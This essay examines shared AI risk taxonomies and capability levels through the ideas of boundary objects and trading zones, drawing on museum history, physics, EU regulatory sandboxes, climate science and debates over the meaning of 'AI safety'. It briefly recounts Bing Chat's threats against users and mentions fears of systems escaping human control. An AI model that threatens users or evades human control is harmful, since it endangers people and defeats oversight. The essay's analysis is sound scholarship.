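# Shared risk taxonomies as coordination devices among AI labs, regulators and researchers

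## Boundary objects and trading zones: how groups cooperate without agreeing

The European Union's 2024 AI Act classes software that judges job applicants as "high-risk". A small company that builds such software treats the law's requirements as a design specification, the national authority treats them as obligations to enforce, and a researcher who tests hiring software can treat them as a benchmark. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) uses such a recruitment tool to show how people with different jobs can organise their work around the same legal words.

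AI companies, governments and researchers now share many categories for AI risks and capabilities. Some belong to risk taxonomies, which classify the harms AI may cause by source, kind or severity. Others belong to capability-level schemes, which sort AI systems into ranked levels by what they can do and often attach duties to each level. The groups that use these schemes want different things from them and often mean different things by the same words. Sociologists and historians of science have studied this situation for decades, because much of science depends on people who cooperate without sharing aims or theories. Two of their ideas, the boundary object and the trading zone, explain how such cooperation is possible.

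### The museum at Berkeley

The sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer developed the idea of a boundary object in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (1989), using records of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at the University of California, Berkeley, from 1907 to 1939. Annie Alexander, an amateur naturalist and heir to a Hawaiian shipping and sugar fortune, founded the museum in 1908 and chose the zoologist Joseph Grinnell as its first director. It was a research museum from the start and had no public exhibits.

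Darwin had written little about which environmental forces drive natural selection, and Grinnell wanted a theory of how environments change and push species to change with them. For that he needed detailed records, kept over decades, of which animals lived where, at what season and time of day, and many people to gather them. Alexander cared about conservation. California's wildlife was disappearing as farms and towns spread, and she wanted to record it before it was gone. She paid for the building and the salaries, approved the expeditions and contributed over 20,000 specimens, but she had little interest in the content of Grinnell's theory.

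The amateur collectors enjoyed camping and trying to outwit the animals, and they hoped their conservation work would gain some scholarly standing. The trappers wanted money. Alexander complained in 1911 that it was hard to persuade a trapper to kill an animal "without whacking him on the head", which broke the skull. The university's administrators were trying to catch up with eastern universities and judged the museum by the funds and prestige it brought in.

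Grinnell gave the collectors a form and a set of rules, and neither side converted the other to its views. The collectors had to record the exact place of capture, including altitude and county, describe the habitat, number everything from one expedition in a single series, and write full notes even where the information looked useless. An amateur could follow these rules without knowing any evolutionary theory. Star and Griesemer say the project succeeded largely because the rules fixed how to collect but left everyone free to disagree about why. The rules had to be strict enough to make the specimens useful to Grinnell, but light enough that collectors could still enjoy the camping trip.

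Collectors gave the museum skins, skulls and pages of notes. The museum's scientists compiled checklists of the species found at each locality, used them to map ecological zones, and laid these maps over maps of temperature, rainfall and other conditions. Grinnell treated the condition whose lines best matched the zones as a candidate for the factor that limited a species' range. Collectors didn't need this analysis, because they valued the same specimens as part of an enjoyable day outdoors and as a way to preserve a little of California.

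The bird is a boundary object, which Star and Griesemer define as an abstract or concrete thing that is "plastic enough to adapt to local needs" yet "robust enough to maintain a common identity across sites". Its structure is loose when the groups use it in common and becomes tighter when a single group uses it for its own purposes. Sociologists call its openness to different readings interpretive flexibility. Star and Griesemer found four types of boundary object at the museum, each suited to a different obstacle to cooperation.

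| Type | What it is | At the museum | The obstacle it deals with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | An indexed pile of things from which each group takes what it needs | The specimen collection | Groups work with different units of analysis |
| Ideal type | A description drawn from many cases, vague enough to adapt to each | The species, which matches no single specimen exactly | Groups work at different degrees of abstraction |
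| Coincident boundaries | One outline with different contents | The map of California: campsites and trails for collectors, shaded "life zones" for biologists | Groups have different goals and collect data differently |
| Standardised form | A blank that everyone fills in the same way | The sheet a collector completed for each animal | People work far apart |

They did not regard the list as complete, and real cases mix the types.

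Some features of the museum do not carry over easily to AI. Most of its participants shared the broad goal of preserving California's nature, and the rest were paid. Nobody designed the boundary objects as such; they grew out of the work, whereas a committee or company usually drafts an AI risk taxonomy and hopes that others will adopt it. The evidence is also limited, because Star and Griesemer relied on central archives, which hold the letters of the director and the patron but very little from the trappers, and they acknowledge a managerial bias. The arrangement clearly suited Grinnell, but it is harder to know how well it suited Knowles, the trapper in Alexander's letter. Star and Griesemer also point out that groups with conflicting views can settle matters in other ways, including coercion, silencing and imposing one side's scheme.

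### Star's correction

As the idea became popular, researchers stretched it, and by 2010 they were using the term "boundary object" for almost anything that two groups interpreted differently. That year, in *This is Not a Boundary Object*, Star reminded them that the original account had three components: interpretive flexibility, the work needs and arrangements that the groups share, and movement back and forth between a loose common use and a precise local use. Most of the literature had kept the first and dropped or confused the other two.

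A boundary object needs more than flexible interpretation. Guests may disagree about whether a stuffed owl on a mantelpiece is charming or ghastly, but no one's work depends on it. In Grinnell's collection, the collector's standing and the biologist's map both depended on the same labelled owl skin. Groups must also be able to move between loose and exact versions of the object. Collectors and biologists could talk loosely about "the owl" when they met, then the collector could return to a particular canyon on a particular morning, and the biologist to a subspecies and a life zone. The guide *The Boundaries of Boundary Objects* therefore concludes that studying the context around an object is more productive than listing the ways people interpret it.

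The correction gives a usable test for AI vocabulary. "High-risk" passes because a company and an authority have to complete an assessment together, and each has a more exact version of the term to work with. A phrase like "trustworthy AI" in a joint press statement, on which no test, filing or decision depends, is flexible but only resembles a boundary object. Such a phrase may be worse than useless, since without any check between the groups, each can wrongly believe that the others read it the same way.

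Star also observed, in a passage that Moore quotes on his research blog, that over time people, "often administrators or regulatory agencies", tend to try to control the movement between the loose and the precise versions of a boundary object and to make the two equivalent. A legislature does this when it takes a word from researchers and gives it a statutory definition, and a standards body does it when it writes the official test for a legal phrase. Outsiders can then check whether a company complies, but a group with a different local version has to give it up or keep it under another name.

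### Trading zones

Peter Galison, a historian of physics at Harvard, concluded in the 1980s that twentieth-century physics consisted of three fairly independent groups: theorists, experimenters and instrument makers. They had their own journals and conferences, and they often disagreed about which entities exist and what counts as showing that they do. Their independence helped explain why experimenters could carry on much as before through a theoretical upheaval such as special relativity in 1905. In *Trading with the Enemy*, Galison (2010) recalls that he had hoped for a picture of physics like a New England stone wall but ended up with plywood that was coming apart. He could not explain how the three groups managed to talk to each other.

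Galison found an answer in anthropology. People from very different cultures trade with each other all the time, and Galison's *Trading Zone* points out that they can agree on the rules of exchange while giving the goods utterly different significance, and even while disagreeing about what the exchange itself means. In his example, one party trades a salt shaker for a statuette, which may be a religious object to one of them and an ornament to the other. They need to agree only that the two items can be exchanged. Galison calls this incomplete coordination, and he calls the setting in which people arrange it a trading zone, which is partly a physical place and partly a set of symbols.

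Galison's best-known case is wartime radar. To locate targets accurately, a radar set needs short waves, and at those wavelengths ordinary wires, capacitors and resistors stopped working because they were about as long as the waves and behaved as antennae. Galison explains that engineers had to build new components out of copper boxes, slits and hollow cylinders, and needed physicists to work out how waves would travel through them. At the radar laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the two professions could barely communicate at first. They got by with simplified shared concepts such as the "equivalent circuit", which a physicist could read as shorthand for a calculation in field theory and a radio engineer could read as an addition to a familiar toolkit. *Large-scale innovative projects as temporary trading zones* takes the laboratory as a model for big one-off projects,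 in which the task is so unusual and the disciplines so many that the participants practically have to invent a language.

In the development of particle detectors, the goods traded were equipment and skill. After the war, physicists tracked particles in bubble chambers, tanks of liquid in which passing particles leave trails of bubbles. Luis Alvarez knew how to switch a hydrogen liquefier from supplying the American H-bomb programme at Eniwetok atoll to supplying bubble chambers at Berkeley. Staff and money also moved between weapons work and research, and physicists adopted a factory-like organisation in which some people built the instruments and others used them. Weapons builders and physicists could make these exchanges without sharing a purpose.

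Galison borrowed the stages of such exchange from linguists who study contact between peoples. A jargon is a handful of terms for one narrow purpose. A pidgin is a simplified language for a wider range of dealings. A creole is a full language, rich enough for poetry and for discussion of the language itself. One of his models was the linguist Tom Dutton's history of Police Motu, an exchange language of Papua New Guinea that grew until people used it for radio programmes and everyday life. Hybrid scientific fields such as physical chemistry have developed to a similar extent.

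The vocabulary of AI risk currently resembles a pidgin. A lawyer and a machine-learning engineer can both use a word like "uplift" (the extra help a model gives someone trying to cause harm, compared with a stated baseline) without knowing much about each other's field. The vocabulary may be starting to become a creole, since some people now spend their whole careers working in it.

One of Galison's later examples makes trading zones and boundary objects look almost the same. It is a rule for synchronizing two clocks by signal. If clock A sends a signal at noon, clock B should be set on its arrival to noon plus half the round-trip time, assuming the signal takes equally long in each direction. French military geographers used this procedure routinely in mapping. The mathematician Henri Poincaré, who was closely involved with the Paris Bureau of Longitude, used it in his physics to define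 "simultaneous" and again in his philosophical writing about time. Galison refuses to treat any of the three uses as the real one from which the others derive. The rule therefore resembles the boundary objects in Star and Griesemer's museum study, which different groups used in different ways.

The two concepts differ mostly in emphasis. "Boundary object" refers to the thing that groups share, and "trading zone" to the setting where they meet and the language they build there. At the museum, a collector could send in a completed form without ever speaking to a theorist, and everyone could keep their existing role. The physicists and engineers at the radar laboratory had to talk to each other, which changed how they worked. A trading zone can therefore produce a new profession, while a boundary object mostly allows existing ones to stay apart. *Building a Transdisciplinary Trading Zone* (2012)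 treats boundary objects as one way to overcome communication barriers between disciplines, together with a common interlanguage and "interactional expertise", the ability to converse competently in a field one does not practise. Treating boundary objects as part of a trading zone suits AI governance well, since risk categories are objects that groups share and discuss in settings such as standards committees and regulators' meeting rooms.

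### When there is no standard yet

Grinnell could hand out a form because he had the authority to design one. Many groups have to start working together before anyone has that authority. Charlotte Lee, who studies collaborative work, followed one such group for over a year from December 2001, spending well over two hundred hours with a museum team designing a travelling exhibition about wild and domestic dogs. The educators, exhibit designers, builders and scientific curators had no agreed procedures for a project of that size and did not agree on who decided what. In *Boundary Negotiating Artifacts*, Lee (2007) gives that name to the documents the team made, which members used both to share information and to argue about where one job ended and another began.

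She sorts these documents into five kinds by their use. People made self-explanation artifacts for themselves, such as one educator's table of material for the exhibition labels. They used inclusion artifacts to propose something new. One designer sketched a theatre about dogs in myth and legend and showed it to the curators, even though the overworked educators had discouraged him from doing so, and the curators got it into the exhibition. Compilation artifacts aligned two groups just long enough to hand over information, as when a designer and an educator built a table showing the graphic artists which pictures went with which labels.

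Structuring artifacts set out the plan for everyone and caused the worst fights. The curators wrote a long narrative that they took to be the framework of the exhibition. The educators treated it as raw material and wrote their own summary, which soon replaced it. One curator was stunned to find whole concepts changed or gone. Finally, borrowed artifacts were documents that one group took from another for a use their makers had not foreseen. The builders' coordinator could not get a plain list of what he had to build, so he cut up his colleagues' papers and glued together a page for each exhibit.

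Lee complains that the older concept of the boundary object had become a catch-all. She observes that standardisation is part of the definition of at least two of its four types, so groups without standards fall outside it, yet researchers still applied the term to whatever passed between such groups. In her view, the table for the graphic artists came very close to being a boundary object but did not qualify, because its makers invented its headings as they went along and had to explain how to read it.

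That seems too strict. Grinnell conceded to Alexander in 1907 that his own recording system "seems complex at first reading", and collectors had to learn it before it worked. Negotiating artifacts and boundary objects are better understood as stages than as different kinds of object. People argue over a document, and if they stop arguing and keep using it, it has become a boundary object. Lee allows for this, calling her artifacts possible predecessors of boundary objects. She suspects that boundary objects are more common in routine work, and negotiating artifacts in new and complicated work.

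In 2026 two papers applied Lee's idea to AI regulation, which is new and complicated. The EU's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting in which a national authority advises and supervises a company while it develops and tests an AI system. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues describe the sandbox as a place of boundary negotiation with two main boundary objects, the AI system and the legal requirements that apply to it. Legislators wrote those requirements in general terms, and the harmonised technical standards meant to make them specific were still missing when the paper appeared.

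The company with the recruitment tool has to turn terms such as "robustness", "fairness" and "human oversight" into tests. It proposes a way to assess fairness, the authority responds with its reading of the law, and the company revises both the system and the test. After some rounds, the two sides have a provisional meaning they can work with. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues count several kinds of document and software as negotiating artifacts in this process. One is a machine-readable file in which each side records its requirements and testing aims. When the file hardly changes from round to round, the parties can tell that the meaning has settled. Dashboards show each profession a different view of the same results. At the end, the company and the authority write a joint exit report, which other authorities can consult when the same phrase comes up again.

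More contentiously, they argue that some legal uncertainty is necessary, because if lawmakers fixed every term in advance, nobody could learn from practice what the terms should require. They sensibly limit this to uncertainty "within reasonable bounds", since surveys they cite link it to hesitant investment and uneven preparation among companies. Small firms must also pay for their share of the learning themselves.

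Separate sandboxes may also settle on different meanings. In *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making*, Landa-Oregi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026) warn that a company working in several member states may meet different expectations in each. They also report the European Parliament's concern that companies will pick the least strict sandbox. Agreement within one trading zone can therefore lead to disagreement between zones and harm the people the law is meant to protect.

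Landa-Oregi and colleagues built a tool for these encounters over three rounds of design. It holds a catalogue of tests and datasets, and it guides users from a legal requirement to a measurement, then to a shared dashboard and a report. They have good reason to want the professions to read the results together, because an accuracy figure alone doesn't show whether a system is acceptable for a particular use. An object detector that is 99% accurate may be fine for a security camera but wholly unacceptable for spotting pedestrians from a self-driving car. They leave the qualitative evaluation of the tool to future work. The two papers share several authors, one of whom helped propose the testing software that Deckenbrunnen and colleagues present as a promising negotiating artifact. Together the papers make a plausible case for how a sandbox could work, but evidence from sandboxes in operation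 would be much more useful.

### Where taxonomies and level schemes fit

A risk taxonomy most resembles the repository, one of Star and Griesemer's four types of boundary object. Its makers collect possible harms and group them under headings, and others take what they need. A company can draw on it for a test plan, a regulator can look for harms that no law covers, and a researcher can count the studies that address each heading, all without discussing their purposes with one another. However, users can easily overlook a harm that has no heading of its own. Grinnell wrote of his museum that "any fact, specimen, or record left out of order is lost". The taxonomy's makers choose the headings for every later user, including people who had no part in drafting it.

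A single legal category such as "high-risk" is more like a coincident boundary. The company, the authority and the researcher agree on the category's limits, and that recruitment software falls within them, but each fills the category with different contents. The technical documentation the law then requires is a standardised form.

A capability-level scheme is an ideal type. Each level describes a typical system and matches no actual system exactly, just as the description of a species matches no actual specimen exactly. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which began partly as a ranking of models, are one of several examples. The vagueness lets developers with quite different models all say roughly where they stand, but it becomes a problem once obligations depend on the levels. A naturalist can leave an odd specimen unclassified for years, whereas a company that has promised stronger safeguards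 at the next level has to decide whether a particular model has reached it, usually with a release date approaching. For that, the company needs its own precise test to apply the loosely defined level that everyone shares, and in most cases the company that wants to release the model also writes the test.

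## Arguments for and against leaving shared terms vague

A company that writes its own test for a shared danger level benefits from a loose definition, which gives it more tests to choose from. Anyone who has to rely on the result has reason to want a tighter one. Yet legal and organisational scholars have made a serious case for leaving some shared language open, and parts of that case apply to AI.

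### Agreeing on what to do but not on why

People can support the same law to protect endangered species for different reasons. Some may believe that humans have duties to nature, others that the species keep an ecosystem stable, and others that an obscure plant may one day yield a medicine. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, calls this an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on what to do, and perhaps on a modest reason for doing it, without settling the deeper theory.

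The US Sentencing Commission reached such an agreement when its seven members had to write guidelines for criminal punishment. Some people urged the commission to rank crimes by how much punishment they deserved, but its members disagreed on the ranking. Others wanted sentences that would deter crime, but nobody had evidence linking small differences in punishment to the amount of crime prevented. Stephen Breyer, one of the members, later explained that there were "such good arguments all over the place pointing in opposite directions". The commission gave up on both theories and based the guidelines mainly on the average sentences that judges had given in the past, with specific reasons where it departed from them.

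Several of Sunstein's arguments for these agreements apply outside the courtroom. Busy people can reach such agreements. The losers "lose a decision, but not the world", because nobody has declared their deepest convictions wrong, and they may win next time. People can also change their minds about particular cases as new facts arrive, whereas a finished theory would have settled those cases in advance. Sunstein admits that an agreement can have these advantages and still be bad. Everyone might agree on the meaning of a bad rule, such as one that forbids anyone under twenty to work. The commission may also have copied past judges' prejudices when it copied their sentences.

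The species law and the sentencing guidelines are vague about reasons but fairly exact about conduct. Other agreements are vague about conduct too. People agree that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion, and legislators agree that regulation should be "feasible" or provide "a margin of safety". Sunstein observes that people who never took part in such agreements have to decide later what the agreements require. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, still calls agreement on abstract phrases such as "freedom of speech" crucial to making constitutions. But in the best-known statement of the idea, *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) describes people who disagree about an abstraction as moving to something more particular.

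Many shared AI terms do not specify what conduct they require or rule out. A company and a regulator may both want to prevent "unacceptable risk" and still disagree about whether each model they examine poses it. Sunstein's best arguments therefore support using a vague AI term only when someone has tied it to a specific action.

In 2021 the AI policy researchers Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed such agreements for their own field, where some people studied present harms such as biased algorithms and others studied dangers from much more capable future systems. Stix and Maas feared that policymakers would come to see the two camps as rival interest groups. They recommended joint policies wherever the underlying disagreement was unlikely to end soon and the practical problem was urgent. For example, both camps could support norms of caution about publishing research that others might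 misuse, one because of criminals and disinformation today and the other because of what advanced systems might do later. One precedent they cited was the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s, who kept to concrete policy goals and helped prepare the way for the treaty of 1972.

Stix and Maas also saw how their proposal could go wrong. If two camps never examine their disagreement, neither knows where the agreement ends, and it may break without warning. The camps may also skip a conversation that would have led both to a better policy. The worst outcome would be agreement on a phrase like "responsible AI development" that commits nobody to anything and discourages debate about the principle. Stix and Maas preferred something like a certification scheme with named safety tests.

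The communication scholar Eric Eisenberg argued in 1984 that people in organisations often speak unclearly on purpose and with good results, which he called strategic ambiguity. Departments with different priorities can each regard a loosely worded goal as their own, and the loose wording leaves room to change course. It also lets leaders deny having meant something, which Eisenberg considered useful but critics of AI companies would consider dangerous. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) gives examples from politics. The slogan "we are the 99%" brought together people angry about debt, housing, wages and political corruption, and diplomats draft open clauses so that states with conflicting interests can sign the same text.

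### The climate sensitivity range

Climate science has a long record of what can happen when groups share a figure whose meaning shifts. Climate sensitivity is the warming of the Earth's surface that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. In 1979 a panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated it at between 1.5 and 4.5 °C. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt writes in *Climate sensitivity* (2006) that one climate model gave 2 °C and another gave 4 °C, and Charney added half a degree at either end for error.

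The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, still gave the same range in 2001. It raised the lower end to 2 °C in 2007 and returned it to 1.5 °C in 2013. In 1998, Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues called the range an anchoring device. Scientists kept the numbers fixed while they adapted what the numbers meant, which gave very different groups a common point of reference.

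Charney relied on two models, but by 2006 researchers could also estimate sensitivity from twentieth-century warming, the effects of volcanic eruptions and the climate of the last ice age. None of these was precise alone, and the twentieth-century record allowed anything from 1 to 10 °C. Schmidt reports that James Annan and Julia Hargreaves combined all three statistically and found a value close to 3 °C, with 95% limits of 1.7 and 4.9 °C. Their method was far better than Charney's, but the result was very near his rough estimate. Charney had not attached a probability to his range, whereas in 2013 the IPCC called the same range "likely", which it defines as a probability of at least 66%.

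Bård Lahn explains in *Boundary Objects* that people's idea of climate sensitivity itself also changed. Modellers first used it to compare their models, by doubling the carbon dioxide in each one and looking at how strongly the model responded. Then assessment reports began using it to tell governments how much warming to expect, and people came to treat it as a measurable property of the planet.

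The range gave officials a simple figure they could use without understanding the models. Bert Bolin, who chaired the IPCC, made it one of his main messages to the first conference of countries in the UN climate convention, in Berlin in 1995. It also created demand for research, because governments now wanted a better estimate of the real value. The figure looked settled to negotiators even though it was still an open problem for modellers. In 2021 the IPCC finally narrowed the likely range to between 2.5 and 4 °C, with a best estimate of 3 °C.

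The range for climate sensitivity is an encouraging precedent, but AI risk categories often lack what made it work. Sensitivity is a physical quantity, so better evidence could eventually correct the range, whereas no measurement will show where "unacceptable risk" begins. Climate scientists also kept a public record of the basis for the range. The IPCC has charted each assessment since Charney's alongside its lines of evidence, so readers can see that assessments with the same figures relied on different evidence.

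Lahn's chapter also covers the global warming potential, a measure that converts each greenhouse gas into an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide. In the late 1980s some countries, above all the United States, wanted climate policy to cover every greenhouse gas, so scientists developed the measure to compare them. The result depends heavily on the period chosen, because some gases stay in the air much longer than others. The IPCC's first report therefore offered figures for three periods "as candidates for discussion". Policymakers soon adopted the measure as a plain fact about the climate and used it to calculate emission allowances and the price of carbon credits. Traders in carbon markets treated it as a conversion rate, although scientists considered the choice of period an open question.

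### Words with a rich meaning and a narrow one

To most people, "alignment" suggests that an AI system shares human values. A developer who reports progress on alignment may mean only that a model scored higher on a measure built from people's stated preferences. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, find the same pattern in "hallucination", "reasoning", "agent" and other AI terms. Polysemy, where a word has several related meanings, is usually harmless. It becomes strategic when a speaker benefits from the rich everyday meaning and can fall back on the narrow technical one if anybody objects, a practice LaCroix and colleagues call "glosslighting".

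They compare it with insinuation, in which the speaker says something harmless and the listener infers the rest. George W. Bush used to cite the Dred Scott case, a notorious Supreme Court ruling on slavery, as an example of a wrong decision. Opponents of abortion could hear in this a willingness to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, though Bush had not said so. An AI example is a much-cited paper by Jason Wei and colleagues on chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Wei and colleagues left open in the text whether the model was really reasoning, but the title says that the method "elicits reasoning".

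LaCroix and colleagues count ambiguity as strategic if the misunderstanding is foreseeable and institutions reward it, even when the speaker sincerely holds one reading. This is realistic about large companies, where the engineer who defines a term and the marketer who advertises with it may never meet. But it also makes strategic ambiguity very easy to allege, because almost any technical word taken from everyday speech will mislead someone. Physicists have used "work" and "force" in technical senses for centuries without being suspected of deception. Better evidence would be an organisation using the broad meaning when it asks for trust or money and the narrow meaning when someone asks what it promised. LaCroix and colleagues argue from examples of usage and don't measure what audiences understood.

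### Counterfeit boundary objects

A shared term can also do damage when nobody is trying to gain from it. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone, 2026) introduces the term "counterfeit boundary object" for such cases. In this account, groups that share an ordinary boundary object cooperate while knowing that they read it differently, whereas groups that share a counterfeit read it in incompatible ways and each believe that the others read it as they do. A term can therefore be very vague without being counterfeit, as long as its users know that their readings differ.

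Lasser-Chere and colleagues also argue that a counterfeit arises when people carry a word out of its home discipline without noticing that its old assumptions come with it, whereas the local meanings in a trading zone develop there. Their main concern is psychological vocabulary such as "learning", "memory", "values" and "trust". It is fair to say that a model learned something in training, because training adjusts the numerical weights that determine its output. But a deployed agent's weights are normally fixed, so someone who says that the agent "is learning from its interactions with you" has slipped into an unsound use of the word.

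A manager who misses the slip might treat an agent like a maturing employee and give it more freedom after a year without mistakes. Lasser-Chere and colleagues accept that a good record is evidence of reliability under familiar conditions, as it is for any software, but deny that it is evidence of a character that will hold up in unfamiliar ones.

Lasser-Chere and colleagues open with Microsoft's Bing Chat, which in February 2023 produced declarations of love for a journalist and threats against users. Microsoft wrote that long conversations could make the model "confused", and limited their length. Lasser-Chere and colleagues suggest that this wording drew attention to remedies suited to a confused person and away from others, such as software that detects when a model's output drifts from its normal pattern. They concede that the limit made technical sense anyway, and that they cannot show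 different wording would have led to different engineering. Their paper is a conceptual analysis, which explains how a counterfeit could lead to a bad decision but doesn't estimate how often one does.

Their account of the ordinary boundary object is also stricter than Star and Griesemer's original definition, which does not require users to know that their readings differ. An amateur collector at Berkeley may well have assumed that Grinnell wanted an owl for the same reasons he did. The mistake would have done no harm, because the form specified exactly what to record. A false belief about other people's readings becomes dangerous when someone makes a decision that depends on it.

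The 2 °C limit on global warming is harder to classify. According to Lahn, the European Union adopted it in 1996 believing it came from the science, and public debate has often presented it as a scientific finding. Scientific papers usually call it a political target, and the IPCC has never endorsed any temperature as the point where climate change becomes dangerous. Many people were therefore wrong about how others understood the limit, but they all meant the same temperature, and governments could negotiate over it. The misunderstanding would matter most to anyone who thought scientists had certified 2 °C as safe.

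### What a precise definition can break

Defining a misleading term is an obvious remedy, but it has drawbacks. Gur-Arieh and colleagues study a new way these drawbacks arise, which they call ambiguity collapse. It happens when a large language model has to interpret a term with several legitimate readings and settles on one without the argument and justification that people would normally go through. In 2023 an Iowa school district had to comply with a state law against library books that depict "sex acts", and it used ChatGPT to screen the catalogue instead of having staff review each book. The Bible is a classic borderline case under such a law, and a plain yes or no hides that.

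Courts and agencies also settle what terms mean, but usually through a recognised procedure with named decision-makers, stated reasons and a chance to appeal. A model answers in confident prose, and users often take its answer as final.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues list "coalition fracture" as a risk. It happens when someone fixes the meaning of an open term and the members of a coalition stop cooperating because they discover that they had never meant the same thing by it. They cite work by Diane Coyle and Adrian Weller on machine learning in criminal justice and other areas of policy. Machine learning software needs an explicit objective, so policymakers have to state trade-offs that they had left unspoken to keep everyone's support. The paper by Gur-Arieh and colleagues is also conceptual, and its examples mostly show where a coalition could break up.

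A coalition in climate politics did break, over what became known as the Bali Box. In 2007 the IPCC published figures in a box showing how far developed countries, as a group, would have to cut emissions to meet the 2 °C target. Lahn recounts that negotiators in Bali used the figures to discuss how to share the effort fairly, and that quite a wide range of parties accepted them. The scientists who had produced the figures then published an analysis that included the cuts required of developing countries. Critics attacked the numbers as inequitable, both in the negotiations and in scientific journals, and the box lost its authority.

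The scientists acted reasonably in sharing the second set of figures. If the world can emit only so much, any figure for rich countries implies something about what is left for poor ones, even if nobody writes it down. The first version kept the parties together partly by leaving out what some of them would have to give up, and a coalition that breaks up when its members learn the terms may not have been worth preserving.

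Gur-Arieh and colleagues are more convincing about who decides what a term means, and when. In a study they discuss, He and colleagues asked a panel of AI models to judge scenarios under rules that Anthropic had written for training its own models. The models disagreed about what counted as "humanity's benefit" in 85% of the scenarios. He and colleagues treated this as an inconsistency and proposed tighter rules. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think reasonable people differ on the question, and they would worry more if all the models had agreed, because readers would assume only one answer existed.

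An early choice of definition can also become hard to undo. When researchers use a model to label thousands of posts as "toxic" or not, later researchers treat the model's interpretation of the word as correct. The same could happen if someone used a model to sort incidents into the categories of a risk taxonomy. Judges can avoid settling a question too soon by, for example, deciding only the dispute before them or postponing a decision. People who draft risk categories could similarly define a term for one purpose and state that the definition applies only to that purpose.

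### Four questions for judging a shared term

Vagueness that is harmless in a slogan could be ruinous in a licence condition. Four questions about how a shared term is used are therefore more informative than its wording alone.

Vague terms are less risky when users know that their readings differ, because they can ask what the other side means, write a definition into a contract, or decide to accept the difference. Users who don't know will probably find out during a dispute, when each side has already acted on its own reading and has something to lose. This knowledge often varies between groups, so it has to be assessed separately for each one. The political origin of the 2 °C limit, for example, was clearer to specialists than to the public.

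The more important the decision that depends on a shared term, the less vague the term can safely be. If no decision depends on it, the term is not a boundary object by Star's 2010 correction. Scientists could debate the right period for global warming potentials without a deadline, but a company buying carbon credits needed one number on the day of the sale. In AI, the decision may be a model's release, a fine or a payment under a contract, and a difference in interpretation that would barely affect a literature review could reverse any of these.

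The effect of a vague term depends partly on who translates it into a local meaning and whether that meaning is written down. Whoever turns "feasible" into a limit on a particular factory can have more influence on the outcome than the legislators who chose the word, so it matters whether that person has a stake in the result. A written translation lets outsiders check the reading and notice when it changes while the word stays the same. Without one, an organisation can switch between a broad and a narrow meaning, and nobody can prove it.

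Whether to leave a term vague depends partly on who would be harmed if people read it differently, and whether they can object. The people who draft and apply a term seldom bear all the harm from a misunderstanding. Developing countries took part in the climate negotiations, so they could contest the Bali figures, and those that thought 2 °C unsafe helped to get 1.5 °C into the Paris Agreement as a further ambition. A job applicant whom a program rejects under a lenient reading of "fair" has no similar chance to object, and may never learn that another reading was possible.

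## "AI safety" as a shared name for different concerns

Official American accounts of AI safety differ on whether it covers a hiring program that turns away qualified women. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, whose first principle is "Safe and Effective Systems", treats discrimination as a safety problem and recommends independent audits and tight limits on the data a system uses. SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed, was also meant to make AI safer, but it dealt mainly with models that could cause mass casualties or enormous financial damage.

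In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) points out that a model could satisfy either text and fail the other. A chatbot that shows no bias in any audit might still help someone make a weapon, while a discriminatory hiring program is very unlikely to kill anyone. Wang concludes that "AI safety" is a boundary object.

The two meanings have different histories. The Blueprint's meaning comes from safety science, in which engineers try to reduce a product's risks to an acceptable level under normal operating conditions. SB 1047 dealt more with abnormal conditions, such as a malicious user or a system that escapes human control. Wang traces that worry to the early days of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, and to a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people.

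Both meanings appear in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. Its title includes the words "safe, secure, and trustworthy". Wang finds that safety in the order covers civil rights and job disruption as well as biosecurity and monitoring foreign actors who train models.

The order shows that one text can hold both readings, but Star's 2010 correction also requires the groups to do work that depends on what they share. An official checking housing software for discrimination and an official assessing biological risks could each carry out their part of the order without the other. Both worked under an order signed by the same president and shared some political support, but it isn't obvious that they shared any work.

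Wang's example of American limits on chip exports is closer to the agreements Sunstein described, in which people support the same rule for different reasons. Some officials wanted the limits to compete with China, and some people worried about catastrophe wanted them because they slow the spread of the most powerful systems. Wang objects that tension with China may raise the risk of catastrophe as well as lower it, and that calling the policy "safety" makes this trade-off easy to overlook.

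### Whose safety

Vice President Kamala Harris challenged the catastrophic reading in a speech on 1 November 2023, timed to coincide with the British government's AI Safety Summit. Harris described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake photographs, and asked, "is that not existential for her?" Wang takes Harris to be asking whose safety the summit was about. Existential risk concerns humanity as a whole, so people who study it may see no need to ask which people are at risk. For people who study welfare systems or hiring software, that is often the main question, because a system can work well for the average person and badly for a particular group.

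Harris kept the word "safety" but asked governments to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity to threats to individuals. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, calls this smart politics but a mistake. Chen argues that critics of the industry who accept the term also accept the remedies that go with it, such as audits, standards and reporting requirements. A company can pass every audit while still collecting personal data and weakening the position of its workers, which Chen considers the real problem.

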